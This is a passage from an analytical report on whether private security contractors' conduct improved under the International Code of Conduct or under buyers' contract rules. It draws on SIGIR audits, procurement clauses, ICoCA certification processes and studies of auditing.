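SIGIR found the records incomplete even for the year they covered. One firm said it had reported 55 incidents, but the military's main database had only 49 of them. A second military office, which was supposed to follow up every serious incident, tracked only 43% of those in the main database. For one review meeting, that office produced an analysis that listed no graduated force responses by convoys in the last three months of 2008, although its own files contained two, as well as ten by guards at fixed posts. None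 of the officials SIGIR asked could see what security firms working as subcontractors were doing.

Commanders were sometimes quick to claim success. They issued new road rules for contractors in March 2009 and told SIGIR that a measurable drop in both traffic accidents and graduated force responses had followed. SIGIR published its audit on 30 April, so the claim rested on a few weeks of data at most.

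SIGIR's *Investigation and Remediation Records Concerning Incidents of Weapons Discharges* (2009), a second audit, covers only shots fired. It lists 109 incidents involving the Defense Department's security firms between May 2008 and February 2009, none of which killed or injured an Iraqi civilian. Guards at fixed posts were involved in 71 incidents and convoys in 38. Forty-two were accidents, such as a guard firing his rifle while cleaning it. In 20 others, according to the incident reports, US soldiers had ordered the guards to fire.

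If missions ran at a steady pace through the year, 38 convoy incidents would be about one per 2,000 missions, far below Blackwater's one in 33. The rates aren't directly comparable, because many of these convoys carried supplies instead of escorting diplomats through Baghdad, and nobody has published a 2007 rate for the same firms. The result on civilian casualties is more persuasive, though it also depends on what the firms reported. The military lacked the paperwork to confirm how it had responded to 56 of the 109 incidents.

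The same audit shows why counts per firm can mislead. EOD Technology had 49 of the 109 incidents. A military official attributed this to its large workforce and many contracts, and random visits to the firm's sites had found no systemic problem. A firm with one incident may have been careful or had very few guards.

SIGIR's *Field Commanders See Improvements in Controlling and Coordinating Private Security Contractor Missions* (2009) also draws on accounts from 19 current and former field commanders who worked alongside contractors. Almost all of those who had served in 2007 complained about traffic incidents and the guards' bad behaviour on the roads. Commanders then had no power to stop or reroute a convoy. Under the new rules, firms had to give 72 hours' notice of most missions, and commanders could refuse them. The more recent commanders called the system effective and could not name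 any recent contractor activity that had interfered with their operations.

This is modest evidence of better conduct, because the 2007 commanders could not name any such activity either, although they complained about driving. SIGIR acknowledged that its data could not support broad conclusions. It had also asked officers about coordination with military operations, and an Iraqi driver forced off the road might have described the same convoys differently.

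The last of these audits, SIGIR's *Monitoring Responsibilities for Serious Incidents Involving Private Security Contractors* (2011), covers the months around the signing of the Code. Traffic accidents and checkpoint incidents made up 57% of the military's reports from September 2010 to May 2011, up from 24% in the 2008–09 records. Officials told SIGIR that attacks and shots fired had once been the main types of incident. The checkpoint incidents seem to have been mostly cases in which the contractors' guards were harassed.

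These figures suggest that the calmer pattern lasted, but they are shares of a total, and SIGIR gave no count of missions for the period. They also omit the guards who protected diplomats, the group with the worst record before Nisour Square. SIGIR repeatedly asked the State Department's security bureau for information but got no useful answer.

### How better reporting can look like worse conduct

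The new rules changed what firms reported as well as what guards did. An embassy official gave SIGIR several possible reasons for the rise in reported traffic accidents, including fuller reporting by firms, more Iraqi drivers on the road and fewer warning signals from convoys. The records alone don't show how much each contributed.

In the invented example, suppose firms had reported only half of the 100 shootings in the first year and all 50 in the second. The record would show 50 shootings in both years, hiding the fall. The recorded rate would more than double, from 5 per 1,000 missions to 12.5, although the true rate rose by only a quarter. Anyone comparing the two years would probably conclude that the firms had got much worse.

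Blackwater's guards hid at least some of their shootings before 2008, so the real improvement on State Department contracts could be larger than the recorded one. But it could also be smaller, because by 2008 a guard who reported a shot was risking his job, which gave him a reason to keep quiet if nobody else had heard it. In 11 accidental shootings where the military withdrew a guard's permission to carry a weapon, eight of the guards were also fired. Cameras and accompanying agents would have made a shot harder to hide in the State Department's convoys than at a guard post on a remote base.

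### Databases built from the news

To study the industry over longer periods and in more places, Avant and Kara Kingma Neu built the Private Security Events Database, described in their 2019 paper of the same name. It covers Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia from 1990 to 2012. They used news reports to record what the firm did in each event, who had hired it, whom it affected and what followed.

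The results give little support to the idea that conduct improved. Most of the events involved no allegation of abuse, but Avant and Neu (2019) report in *What We Can Learn from Looking at Private Security Across Time* that allegations rose unevenly over the two decades, with occasional sharp spikes. Allegations rose roughly in step with the number of reported events, which could have grown because firms were doing more work or because journalists were paying them more attention. The share of events with an allegation therefore stayed about the same. This share is the closest the database comes to a rate, but it is far from a measure of shootings per mission, because uneventful missions seldom make the news.

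The database can't show whether the Code worked, because it leaves out Iraq and Afghanistan and stops the year before ICoCA opened. Even if someone extended it, it would be hard to use for comparing ICoCA's members with other firms. Most of the guards in it worked for companies that the news reports did not name, and Avant and Neu think these were probably local firms, whereas many of ICoCA's members are larger companies that work across borders. The Code's reach may also be limited, since firms that its supporters seldom see may do much of the world's guarding.

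Other datasets have different purposes. *The Commercial Military Actor Database* describes an earlier dataset, from 2011, that covers only contracts with public clients such as governments and international organisations, so it omits firms that work for rebels or multinational companies. The newer database includes them, but the paper shows its value by re-examining how hired firms affect the length of civil wars, not how guards treat civilians.

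ICoCA's Case Map shows what kinds of harm guards do, but it collects individual cases and does not measure rates. The number of cases in a country, like the number of complaints, depends on how hard people have looked there as well as on how guards behave. A country with no cases may have careful guards, or it may have few reporters and no campaign groups.

None of these audits or databases compares guards' conduct before and after the Code, or ICoCA members with similar non-members. Either comparison would need counts of shootings and missions for named firms over several years. The closest public figures, for Blackwater and DynCorp, end in 2007.

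### What the records support

The evidence of improvement is good for one group of guards, those who protected American diplomats in Iraq. They used their weapons far less in 2008 than in 2007, and the drop is too large to be explained by fewer convoys or a change in definitions. It is less certain that they became more careful, because the threat was shrinking too. According to records from 2008 and 2009, the Defense Department's guards behaved fairly well, with few shots fired from convoys and no civilian casualties in ten months of reports. Their conduct was probably better than in 2007, but the evidence for that comparison is what commanders remembered.

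There is very little evidence about contractors outside those two groups. Subcontractors and firms with private clients barely appear in the Iraqi records. The complaints about convoy guards on Afghanistan's Kandahar route date from 2010, so whatever had improved in Iraq had not improved there.

Avant's account implies that contractors' behavior improved from about 2010, but the records are not enough to confirm or refute this. The only improvement they show with any confidence was on State Department contracts in Iraq, almost three years before any firm signed the Code.

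## Was it the code or the buyers?

The one clear improvement in the records, among the State Department's guards in Iraq in 2008, came before any firm had signed the Code. The Code might still explain good conduct in later years, but there are at least four other possible explanations. American buyers took much tighter control of their contractors after Nisour Square. The wars wound down, so guards ran fewer missions and met fewer attackers. Guards lost their immunity in Iraq and risked trial at home. And the firms that joined may already have been the more careful ones.

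Troop withdrawal can't explain the drop in the embassy's count of deadly force incidents in early 2008, because more than 150,000 American troops were still in Iraq then and they didn't leave until the end of 2011. It can explain smaller totals in later years, when there was less to guard. The decline in attacks on convoys is a stronger rival explanation for the 2008 drop, although Blackwater's guards had usually fired first.

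The timing only loosely supports the threat of prosecution as an explanation. American prosecutors did not charge the Nisour Square guards until December 2008, and Iraqi courts gained power over foreign guards on 1 January 2009. Other guards knew the FBI was investigating, so some may have become more careful earlier. But a guard who fired without cause in 2008 had more immediate worries, because the department now had agents and cameras in its convoys and his employer could dismiss him within days.

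The buyers' control is the best remaining explanation for 2008, and the falling threat probably helped. For later years it is harder to separate the code's effect from the buyers', because by then the buyers had started writing the industry's new standards into their contracts.

### What the Pentagon put in its contracts

Congress legislated on private security contractors in combat zones on 28 January 2008, four months after Nisour Square. OMB.report's *Public Law 110-181, Sect 862* lists that law alongside amendments from October 2008 and January 2011. The Defense Department issued an interim rule in July 2009. Department of Defense (2012) then revised the contract terms to require firms to also report the non-lethal measures that guards use against a perceived threat.

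The Code entered Pentagon contracts later, and only indirectly. The section on standards and certification for security contractors in the defence act of January 2011 opens with a review of third-party standards (reproduced in CounselStack's *10 U.S.C. · Chapter 327*). PSC.1 followed in 2012. In January 2015, Department of Defense (2015) made compliance with it a contract term for firms doing security work in designated areas abroad. Nobody had commented on the proposal, perhaps because the firms concerned had already adopted the standard or expected to. From June 2016, Department of Defense (2016) accepted the international version, ISO 18788, as an alternative.

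By January 2015 NATO had ended its combat mission in Afghanistan and the Pentagon was employing far fewer guards there, so the part of the contract that contains the Code took effect after most of the dangerous work was over. If PSC.1 made convoys calmer in Iraq or Afghanistan, it would have had to do so mostly before it was compulsory. That is possible, because some firms adopted it early to be ready for the requirement, but the effect would have come through their preparations rather than anything a contracting officer could enforce.

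The contract clause itself, *252.225-7039 Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), puts four duties on a firm:

- The firm must register its weapons and armoured vehicles, and report every incident in which its guards fire, come under fire, use non-lethal countermeasures, or hurt someone or destroy property.
- It must brief its guards on local law and on the military commander's rules for the use of force.
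- It must cooperate with government investigations and give investigators access to its employees.
- It must comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788.

Only the fourth duty was influenced by the Code, and the other three would exist even without the Montreux meeting. The clause does not mention the Code or ICoCA, although ICoCA says the Pentagon told its general assembly in 2014 that it would treat membership as a sign that a firm complied.

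The buyer also controls the penalties. A contracting officer can order the firm to remove a guard and pay for a replacement. Failures go into databases that officials check before awarding the next contract, and on some contracts the government can withhold or take back part of the fee. Expulsion from ICoCA, by comparison, is a single heavy penalty that works only if others care about it.

If the Pentagon's guards behave well under this clause, it would therefore be hard to tell how much the standard contributed. A guard who knows he must report every shot and can be sent home by an official has reason to be careful even if his company has no real management system. The standard could still matter for things a contracting officer seldom sees, such as how the firm vets recruits or handles villagers' complaints.

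### What survived the procurement rewrite

These rules came under review in 2025, when the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of federal procurement regulations that would keep only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) dates the new civilian text on foreign purchases to 30 September 2025. The military's version took effect on 17 February 2026.

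The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 25*, issued under the Defense Department's new name, keeps the private security clause. Contracting officers must still put it in contracts for guards in combat and contingency operations, among others. They must also specify advanced training in the law of war for private security contractors. They are instructed to use the military's clause in place of a civilian one, which implies that the civilian clause survived too.

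The likely reason is that Congress had legislated. *25.302-1 Scope*, a section of the civilian regulations from before the rewrite, cites the 2008 law and its amendments as the basis for the policy, so officials could not easily cut the policy as unnecessary. The law gives the reporting duties some protection. It is less clear that any statute requires the Pentagon to keep PSC.1 or ISO 18788 in particular, so a later rewrite might drop the standard and leave everything else in place.

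The clause now matters to few firms. The incident reporting rule affects about ten businesses, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Tightens Reporting for Global Security Contractors* (2026), which summarises a Pentagon notice from January. The Congressional Research Service counted 29 security firms working for the Pentagon in Iraq and Afghanistan alone in 2011. The two counts may not cover quite the same firms, but as a customer, the Pentagon clearly can no longer set standards for the whole industry by itself.

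### The State Department's membership rule

The State Department requires more of its security contractors than the Pentagon does. Its Worldwide Protective Services programme hires the armed guards who protect American diplomats, a job Blackwater's guards did under an earlier contract. Since 2013, according to ICoCA, the department has required the programme's contractors to be certified by ICoCA or affiliated with it.

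The 2020 tender for the programme's third round, as reposted in BidNet Direct's *Worldwide Protective Services III*, required a bidder to be a member in good standing, with no suspension or termination, and to confirm in writing that it complied with PSC.1. If several firms bid as a team, each had to meet both conditions. Any subcontractor supplying guards had to be a member in good standing too, as the version in SAM Daily (2020) also states.

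This is what Ryngaert meant by the state returning as a customer. The department gets a screening service without having to run it, and ICoCA gets a penalty that firms fear, because expulsion bars a firm from one of the world's largest guarding contracts, even as a subcontractor.

The membership rule should last for some time. GardaWorld Federal Services won a contract under the 2020 tender in February 2021, and HigherGov lists its duration as ten years, so it runs until early 2031 unless the department ends it sooner. The rule is in one programme's tender, not in the regulations that the procurement rewrite changed. That protects it from the rewrite, but officials could also leave it out of the next tender without changing any regulation.

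GardaWorld's certificate shows how closely certification can be tied to one buyer. The auditing company Intertek (2024) certifies that the firm's management system conforms to PSC.1, but only for its security work in dangerous places under this one State Department programme. The firm first obtained the certificate in May 2015. This part of GardaWorld works for the American government, so a narrow scope is natural, but the certificate covers only the work done for the customer that demanded it.

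None of this evidence shows that the Code caused the improvement of 2008. The State Department began requiring membership five years after its guards started shooting less often, when the agents and cameras were already in place. At most, the rule helped preserve a change the department had made itself.

### Embassies, the UN and an oil pipeline

Switzerland has gone furthest in putting the requirement into law. The Swiss foreign ministry's *2024 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (FDFA, 2025) describes the statute on private security services abroad, which took effect in September 2015. Swiss embassies and other missions in complex environments may hire only ICoCA members, and missions elsewhere are advised to prefer them. Where few or no local firms are members, the ministry tells potential suppliers about the rule in advance, and it reports that several have joined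 as a result.

The ministry's crisis management staff also check on their regular visits that the firms guarding Swiss missions are meeting their contracts, particularly on training and equipment. Few buyers of guard services in dangerous countries have both staff who inspect the guards and a legal duty to choose members.

The same statute regulates Swiss firms that sell security services abroad. In 2024, fifteen companies declared 111 planned activities. The ministry opened one review, banned nothing, and knew of no penalties, although four older cases were still with prosecutors. The lack of bans could mean that the firms followed the rules or that the ministry missed something. Either way, the purchasing rule had the more visible effect on the Code, because it brought in firms from countries where a Swiss regulator has no authority.

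Other public buyers moved earlier and asked for less. In December 2012 the British government chose PSC.1 as the standard for its firms working in dangerous places on land. The UN's 2012 guidelines on hiring armed guards made adherence to the Code a condition for bidders. At that time, a firm could meet this condition by sending the Swiss government a letter, without anyone checking that it followed the Code.

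Some of the newest rules come from companies. TotalEnergies leads the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, which runs from Uganda to the Tanzanian coast, and every security firm working on it must be a member of ICoCA. ICoCA staff visited in March 2026 with a film crew to document how the rule was "driving up security standards on the project", according to ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), the minutes of its April board meeting. The film was promotional, and ICoCA had drawn its conclusion before filming, but the rule and the invitation to the site are real. The staff told the board that an oil company would not have invited them a few years earlier.

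Uganda is a sensible place to test such a rule. ICoCA's staff describe it as the largest exporter of security guards and say that its private guards carry lethal weapons, which leads to more problems with the use of force. Nobody has published a comparison of shootings by the pipeline's guards and by guards at comparable Ugandan sites, but if the pipeline's guards shoot less, that would be much better evidence for the Code than anything from Iraq.

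Law may push more companies in this direction. In its *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024), ICoCA welcomed a new EU directive that obliges large companies to look for human rights harms in their operations and supply chains, noting that its annex specifically mentions contracted security. The EU has since cut the number of companies the directive covers. Most oil and mining companies can still choose whether to require ICoCA membership.

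### Why firms join

If the Code spread because firms believed in it, signing and joining should have gone together. They did not, as the figures show:

| Date | Firms | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 708 | Signatories of the Code, who paid nothing and faced no checks |
| 2018 | 92 | Member firms of ICoCA |
| October 2024 | 157 | 67 certified, 17 transitional, 73 affiliates |
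| October 2025 | 177 | 85 certified, 22 transitional, 70 affiliates |
| April 2026 | 189 | Members and affiliates, more than half of the members and affiliates certified |

The first drop is the most informative. Hundreds of firms promised good conduct when the promise was free, but in 2018 ICoCA had only about one member for every eight firms that had once signed the Code. Some of the missing firms were training or consulting companies with no guards to certify, and others may have closed or merged. Many probably concluded that no customer would pay them more for joining.

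The later growth also needs caution, because most of it may have come from affiliates. These firms have a looser status than members, and many use it as a first step before certification. Without them, ICoCA had 107 member firms in October 2025. If the 2018 figure counts only full members, the association gained just 15 in seven years. But the number of certified firms rose from 67 to 85 in the year to October 2025, while the number of affiliates fell slightly. ICoCA's *Q2* (2025), the minutes of a June board meeting, attributes the fall to firms that had moved towards certification or left.

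In April 2026 a board member asked what was driving this growth. ICoCA's staff said it was largely tendering, because customers in markets such as Iraq and Somalia increasingly require certification. They also said that about 90% of market demand comes from clients. They did not explain how they got this figure, so it's best read as an informed impression. It is still persuasive, because an association founded to change an industry's values might prefer to report that its own arguments had won firms over.

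The staff also named other reasons. They said diplomacy had helped ICoCA reach more countries, but their example was Swiss embassies putting the requirement into contracts, where the embassies were acting as buyers. They also said some companies had joined because they agreed with the association's aims, often after contact with campaign groups, but the minutes don't record how many.

Whether affiliates move up to certification also seems to depend on the buyers. Some never do, which the staff said was either because they can't manage the ISO standard or because their customers don't ask for it. Firms in Uganda, by contrast, may be moving up because they expect certification to become mandatory. If conviction were the main motive, a firm's progress would depend less on what its customers were about to demand.

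Iraq shows how far demand from buyers can spread membership. More ICoCA member firms work there than in any other country, and most of the larger Iraqi security companies now belong, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). By contrast, ICoCA was still looking for a way into South Africa in 2025, though the country had 586,042 working security guards at the end of 2022. ICoCA's staff wondered whether the way in might be through South African companies operating in Ghana. South Africa has its own regulator, and most security customers there have never had to answer for killings like those at Nisour Square. The Code was also written for places where the state is weak, so it has less to offer in South Africa.

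Even customers who support ICoCA may not insist on it. In 2024 its observers, who can attend and advise but not vote, included ten large multinationals, among them BP, Glencore and Rio Tinto. After board members raised concerns about a company that wanted to join as an observer, the staff confirmed in April 2026 that ICoCA had no terms of reference for observers and no rule on considering an applicant's past conduct. One proposal was to ask future applicants for proof of commitment, such as a reference to ICoCA in their purchasing documents. This suggests that some current observers may have no such proof.

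Buyers who choose on price also weaken the system. At a conference in Egypt in May 2025, ICoCA's staff discussed buyers who put cost before quality, and the next month its board discussed clients "focused solely on low-cost procurement". A certified firm has to pay for auditors, training and membership dues. When a contract goes to the lowest bidder, those costs can lose the firm the job, leaving it worse off for taking the Code seriously than a firm that ignores it.

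### Would the members have behaved better anyway?

Even if someone compared ICoCA's members with other firms and found that the members' guards shot fewer people, this wouldn't show that membership had changed anything. In an industry of ten firms of equal size, guards at six might fire their weapons twice per 1,000 missions, and guards at the other four ten times. If only the six careful firms join, members will have a rate of 2 and non-members a rate of 10, although no guard has changed his behaviour. The industry's overall rate is 5.2 before and after.

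This is a selection effect, which the civil society workshop had worried about in 2009. The opposite can also happen. A voluntary scheme can attract firms with bad records, because they may gain the most from looking respectable.

The best-known test comes from the chemical industry, which feared harsh new laws after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and practices on safety and pollution, and required its members to commit to them. At first, no outside auditor checked whether they followed them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used a public register in which American factories must report their toxic releases to compare firms' emissions from 1987 to 1996 with those of others of similar size in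 the same line of business.

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to take part, and that participants then cut their pollution more slowly than firms outside the programme. They attributed this to opportunism. When the public can't tell one chemical company from another, the whole industry shares a good reputation, and each firm benefits from it whether or not it spends money on cleaner equipment. If the association can't detect or won't punish free riders that join and do nothing, the members who do the work have less and less reason to continue.

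The study shows that a scheme with broad industry support, sincere advocates and detailed guidance can produce no better results than having no scheme. It doesn't prove that Responsible Care made firms dirtier, because the firms that joined may have faced problems that were harder to fix, and the statistical controls may not have accounted for them.

ICoCA has campaign groups and governments on its board, outside auditors examine certified firms, and some buyers will drop a firm that ICoCA expels. Responsible Care lacked roughly these advantages in its first decade. But free riders would be much harder to find in private security. King and Lenox could do their study because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it had joined a voluntary program. No government requires security firms in general to publish their shootings and missions.

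The buyers' role makes the comparison harder still. Firms join mostly to win contracts from customers who require it, and those customers also tend to supervise their guards most closely. A member firm's guards might do better because of the Code, because an embassy official watches them, or because the firm was careful enough to win an embassy contract. The most useful comparison would be between guards at the same firm, some working for a customer who requires the Code and others doing similar work for one who doesn't, since Avant and Ryngaert would expect different results there. No firm has published such figures.

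### Subcontractors, Gaza and Wagner

A rule that a customer imposes on one firm can weaken when that firm hires another. The State Department deals with this by requiring subcontractors to be ICoCA members, and the Pentagon by making firms copy its clause into their subcontracts. Under the Pentagon's clause, a contractor's duties also stay the same even if a subcontractor or the government's own oversight fails. This settles who is responsible on paper, but in Iraq the officials SIGIR asked could not see what subcontractors did.

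ICoCA has not solved this either. In April 2026 its staff listed stronger oversight of subcontracting among their priorities, particularly where certified companies pass work to smaller firms. A customer who asks for a certified firm may therefore get guards from a company that no auditor has visited.

Gaza was a test in 2025 of what happens when a customer does not ask for code membership at all. In May, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new American organisation backed by Israel and the United States, began giving out food at a few guarded sites, bypassing the UN's aid system. The American firm Safe Reach Solutions ran the sites, and its subcontractor UG Solutions, also American, supplied armed guards. Neither firm seems to have been a member of ICoCA.

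In July 2025 the Associated Press published accounts from two of the American contractors, along with videos. The contractors said colleagues had fired live ammunition and used stun grenades and pepper spray as hungry people pressed forward for food. They also said many of the guards were poorly vetted. One thought he had seen a bullet hit someone. Safe Reach Solutions replied that nobody had been seriously injured at its sites, and that in scattered incidents guards had fired into the ground and away from civilians to get their attention. UG Solutions defended its recruitment and training, and the foundation called the allegations false. The UN's human rights office attributed most of the killings around the sites to the Israeli army.

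Whichever account is right, the allegations concern matters the Code covers in detail: the vetting of recruits, the use of force against people who pose no serious threat, and a complaints channel for those who get hurt. If the firms had not joined ICoCA, it had no power to inspect or discipline them. In June 2025 the State Department approved $30 million for the foundation. The department requires firms that guard its diplomats to be ICoCA members, but that requirement is part of its guarding contracts and did not automatically apply to its funding of an aid organisation.

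Gaza counts against the idea that the Code has become the industry's ordinary standard, which firms follow whoever the customer is. The firms there were American, many of their guards were American veterans, and the world's press was watching. But Gaza doesn't show that the Code fails where it applies.

The Code had even less influence over Wagner. Wagner's customers in the Central African Republic and Mali were governments that wanted fighters. The Code does not allow private guards to fight as soldiers do, so those governments had no reason to ask for a certificate.

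## What a certificate checks

A customer who asks for a certified security firm relies on several organisations they may never deal with. One writes a standard, another approves the auditors, and the auditors examine the firm. ICoCA then asks its own questions before it issues a second certificate.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Committees under two standards bodies | The US Defense Department funded the drafting | The text, if they buy a copy |
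| Accreditation | A national accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS | The certification body | Which certification bodies it has approved |
| Audit and first certificate | A commercial certification body | The security firm | The certificate, sometimes only on request |
| ICoCA certification | ICoCA's staff and board | Firms' dues and government contributions | The certificate and its scope |

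### From the committee to the audit

A committee under ASIS International, an American association of security professionals, drafted PSC.1, and one under the International Organization for Standardization drafted ISO 18788. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, who took part in the drafting, write in *Certifying Private Security Companies* that business interests such as security firms, their commercial clients and consultants dominated the committees. The Defense Department's money was not supposed to give it a greater say.

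Accreditation is a national body's official approval of a certification body. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was the first to accredit certification bodies for the private security industry, in a pilot scheme that the British Foreign Office supported. UKAS wrote its guidance only after it had accredited the first certification bodies and they had certified the first firms. Under UKAS's *Certifying the Management Systems of Private Security Companies against ANSI/ASIS PSC1* (2019), its assessors visit each certification body's offices and watch it audit at least one security firm a year. They don't have to observe its other audits that year.

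Before an audit, the firm and the certification body sign a contract listing the services, regions and sites that the certificate will cover. The second stage of the audit includes field visits. Auditors should cover every site that contributes to the service, unless the sites are so similar in risk and management that a sample is enough. When choosing the sample, auditors can also consider whether an audit would endanger them or put the firm's own operations at intolerable risk. These allowances are sensible, but they may lead auditors to skip the places where guards are most likely to shoot.

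UKAS expects auditors to look beyond a firm's policies and be able to judge whether its training is credible, whether its insurance covers the number of guards it has declared, and whether it keeps records of accidental shots. They should find out whether local staff have understood the standard, using an independent interpreter if necessary. The audit team also needs someone competent in human rights, either an outside expert or a trained auditor.

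Even a thorough audit of this kind examines the firm's management system, because that is what the standard covers. A firm that trains its guards and records and investigates every shot could in principle pass no matter how many shots they fire. A good auditor would probably ask about a long list of shootings, but the standard sets no maximum.

The certification body alone decides whether to issue the certificate. It normally carries out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit after three years, and it can order a special audit if someone makes serious allegations. UKAS also requires it to have a policy on suspending or withdrawing certificates. That policy should apply, for example, when a firm has not addressed allegations of abuse or has only a superficial grievance procedure.

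Outsiders can see very little of this. Certification bodies must promise by contract to keep sensitive information confidential, because firms would otherwise not let auditors see it. They also keep their audit methods secret from competitors. International rules used to require each body to keep a public directory of valid certificates and what they covered. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt note that since a 2015 revision, certification bodies need only give out this information on request.

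The firm chooses its certification body and pays for the audit, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, since a client they fail may go to a competitor. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt add that few firms want this kind of certificate, so certification bodies are under pressure to keep existing clients. They also warn that a firm paying for an audit may come to treat the certificate as guaranteed.

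### What ICoCA adds

ICoCA's General Assembly approved a certification procedure in 2015. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *General Assembly of Intl Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* describes it as an agreement among the three pillars to align the Code with the industry's new standards. The board compares each standard with the Code, and firms must supply additional information on anything in the Code that the standard lacks. Some governments and companies opposed the board's finding that gaps existed.

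A firm therefore sends ICoCA its first certificate, its audit results, its plans for correcting any faults, and information on how it assesses human rights risks and impacts, meaning whom its work might hurt and how. According to ICoCA (2020), the staff then report to the board, including on whether the certification body is independent and what share of the firm's sites it audited. They recommend approval or rejection, but must try to resolve any problem with the firm before recommending rejection.

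If the board votes to certify a firm, the firm receives a three-year certificate that covers only the audited places and operations. ICoCA can also advise the firm on improving its practices. This advice does not affect the decision and ICoCA does not publish it, so a customer cannot tell a firm that passed easily from one that passed with many suggestions.

ICoCA's own checks have grown since then. According to ICoCA (2024), its staff finished a list of 550 indicators in 2022, drawn from the Code and other human rights standards, and they review it every six months. They also look into an applicant's owners and managers, using sanctions lists, social media, the US State Department's human rights reports and web searches. Where they think it appropriate, they ask campaign groups among ICoCA's members what they know about the firm.

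The certificate that ICoCA (2025) issued to SGA Security, for guarding in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, states only that the company's "systems and policies" fully meet the Code's principles. It runs to 30 September 2028 but is valid only while SGA also holds a current certificate to a recognised standard. The one SGA relied on expired in June 2026, so customers now have to check that SGA has renewed it.

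ICoCA has described certification more generously to clients. In January 2026, its *Certification* page said that certified firms' "procedures and practices" comply with the Code. In the current version, ICoCA promises clients "the maximum assurance their security provider is operating responsibly". It bases this on its monitoring and complaints process as well as on the audit, so the claim depends on how much those can detect.

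### The websites of sixteen firms

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt made the most direct attempt to find out whether certified firms do what the standards require. They drew on four kinds of evidence:

- They had watched the system being built from inside, as contributors to the Code, ICoCA's charter and both standards, as participants in the British pilot, and as observers at ICoCA.
- They had questionnaires and interviews from 2014 and 2015 with governments, firms and campaign groups.
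- They had further interviews from 2014 and October 2017, carried out for research on how the industry is governed.
- They checked the websites of the firms that ICoCA had certified for guarding on land.

In 2018 only 16 of ICoCA's 92 member firms had its certificate, eight through PSC.1 and eight through ISO 18788. The certification body MSS Global had audited 11 of them, and Intertek had audited the other five. The study's main results came from the firms' websites, which MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt examined from February to September 2018. They checked each site for things an outsider ought to be able to find, including the certificate and the area it covered, a public commitment to human rights, some sign that the firm assessed the harm it might do, and a way for outsiders to complain.

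None of the 16 firms met every indicator, and one met none. Two had no accessible grievance mechanism for outsiders. Seven others had one but did not explain how it worked, for example who would hear a complaint or how long it would take. Five of the mechanisms were really for employees reporting wrongdoing. Some existed only in English, and some required a written complaint to a head office in another country. A villager whose car was hit by a convoy would have had little chance of using these.

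Some firms certified before 2016 had got worse since an earlier researcher, David Sebstead, looked at many of the same sites. Two had taken down public certificates. Others had removed human rights policies or statements of commitment, and a link to one firm's grievance mechanism was broken for at least eight months. A couple of firms had improved. If certification gradually made firms take the rules for granted, as the usual theory of norms predicts, the firms certified longest should have been among the best.

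The earlier survey suggests why the grievance mechanisms were so poor. MacLeod asked firms whom they counted as "external stakeholders", meaning people outside the company with an interest in what it does. Some named their own employees. Half of the firms without a certificate left out local communities. The four firms with PSC.1 certificates gave detailed answers, and communities were among the groups they mentioned most. This favours certification, but four firms is a tiny number, and they may have understood the question better even before they were certified.

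The website findings have limits. A website is a small part of a company, and a broken link doesn't show that the firm's guards were rude or violent to anyone. The study covered every firm that qualified, but there were only 16. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt did not check uncertified firms' websites in the same way, so the study can't show that certified firms were no better than others. They also faulted firms for not publishing their certificates with their scope, though they admit PSC.1 does not require this.

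Their role in the drafting could have biased them in either direction. They had reason to want the standards to succeed, which makes their criticism more credible. But they also recommended that certification bodies make more use of outside human rights experts, and both had worked in that field.

Their best argument concerns the auditors. Anyone could see that a certified firm had no complaints page, so a certification body returning every year should have noticed. Under UKAS's 2019 guidance, a firm can lose its certificate for a superficial grievance procedure. That guidance only updated some references in an earlier edition, so the rule was probably already in place. Whether the certification bodies missed the problem or noticed it and did nothing, it is hard to be confident about their checks on things that only they can see, such as vetting files or incident reports. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt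 did find some improvement in how firms understood and carried out processes to respect human rights, but they doubted that certification could be trusted to show it.

This is fairly good evidence of decoupling in the firms' paperwork, though not in their guards' conduct, which the study did not examine.

### Why ICoCA did not repeat the audits

ICoCA certified all 16 firms, and its staff could have found the same gaps online. They did not look mainly because ICoCA's founders had told it not to repeat the auditors' work. Its *Articles of Association* require certification to be "complementary to, and not duplicative of" certification under the standards it recognises. In practice, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt report, this discouraged ICoCA from examining how competent the auditors were or whether firms still met the standard after certification. It largely accepted the auditors' certificates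 without further checks and reviewed only the areas where the standard fell short of the Code.

The rule was a compromise that took nearly two years to negotiate. Campaign groups had not expected ICoCA's certificate to depend on a commercial one. But the Defense Department was already paying for PSC.1 before the talks on ICoCA's charter ended, and firms and governments then argued that no firm should have to pass the same test twice. They also resisted parts of ICoCA's plan for monitoring in the field, because the auditors already made field visits.

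Their argument about cost was reasonable, since audits in dangerous countries are expensive. But the rule removed the check on the quality of the first test. ICoCA's staff could read a firm's audit report but were not allowed to see how the auditors had reached their conclusions, so ICoCA had much less reason to trust those auditors than ones whose work it had tested and found accurate. The staff also could not publish what they read.

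ICoCA's articles also give it powers to monitor firms, including by field review, that are separate from its powers to certify them. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt thought it could use the monitoring powers to re-examine something that auditors had already passed, if its members let it expand its monitoring procedure.

### An experiment with who pays the auditor

Nobody has measured how often auditors of security firms are too lenient. The best evidence on lenient auditing in general comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

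Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. Strict rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years running with the same plant, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

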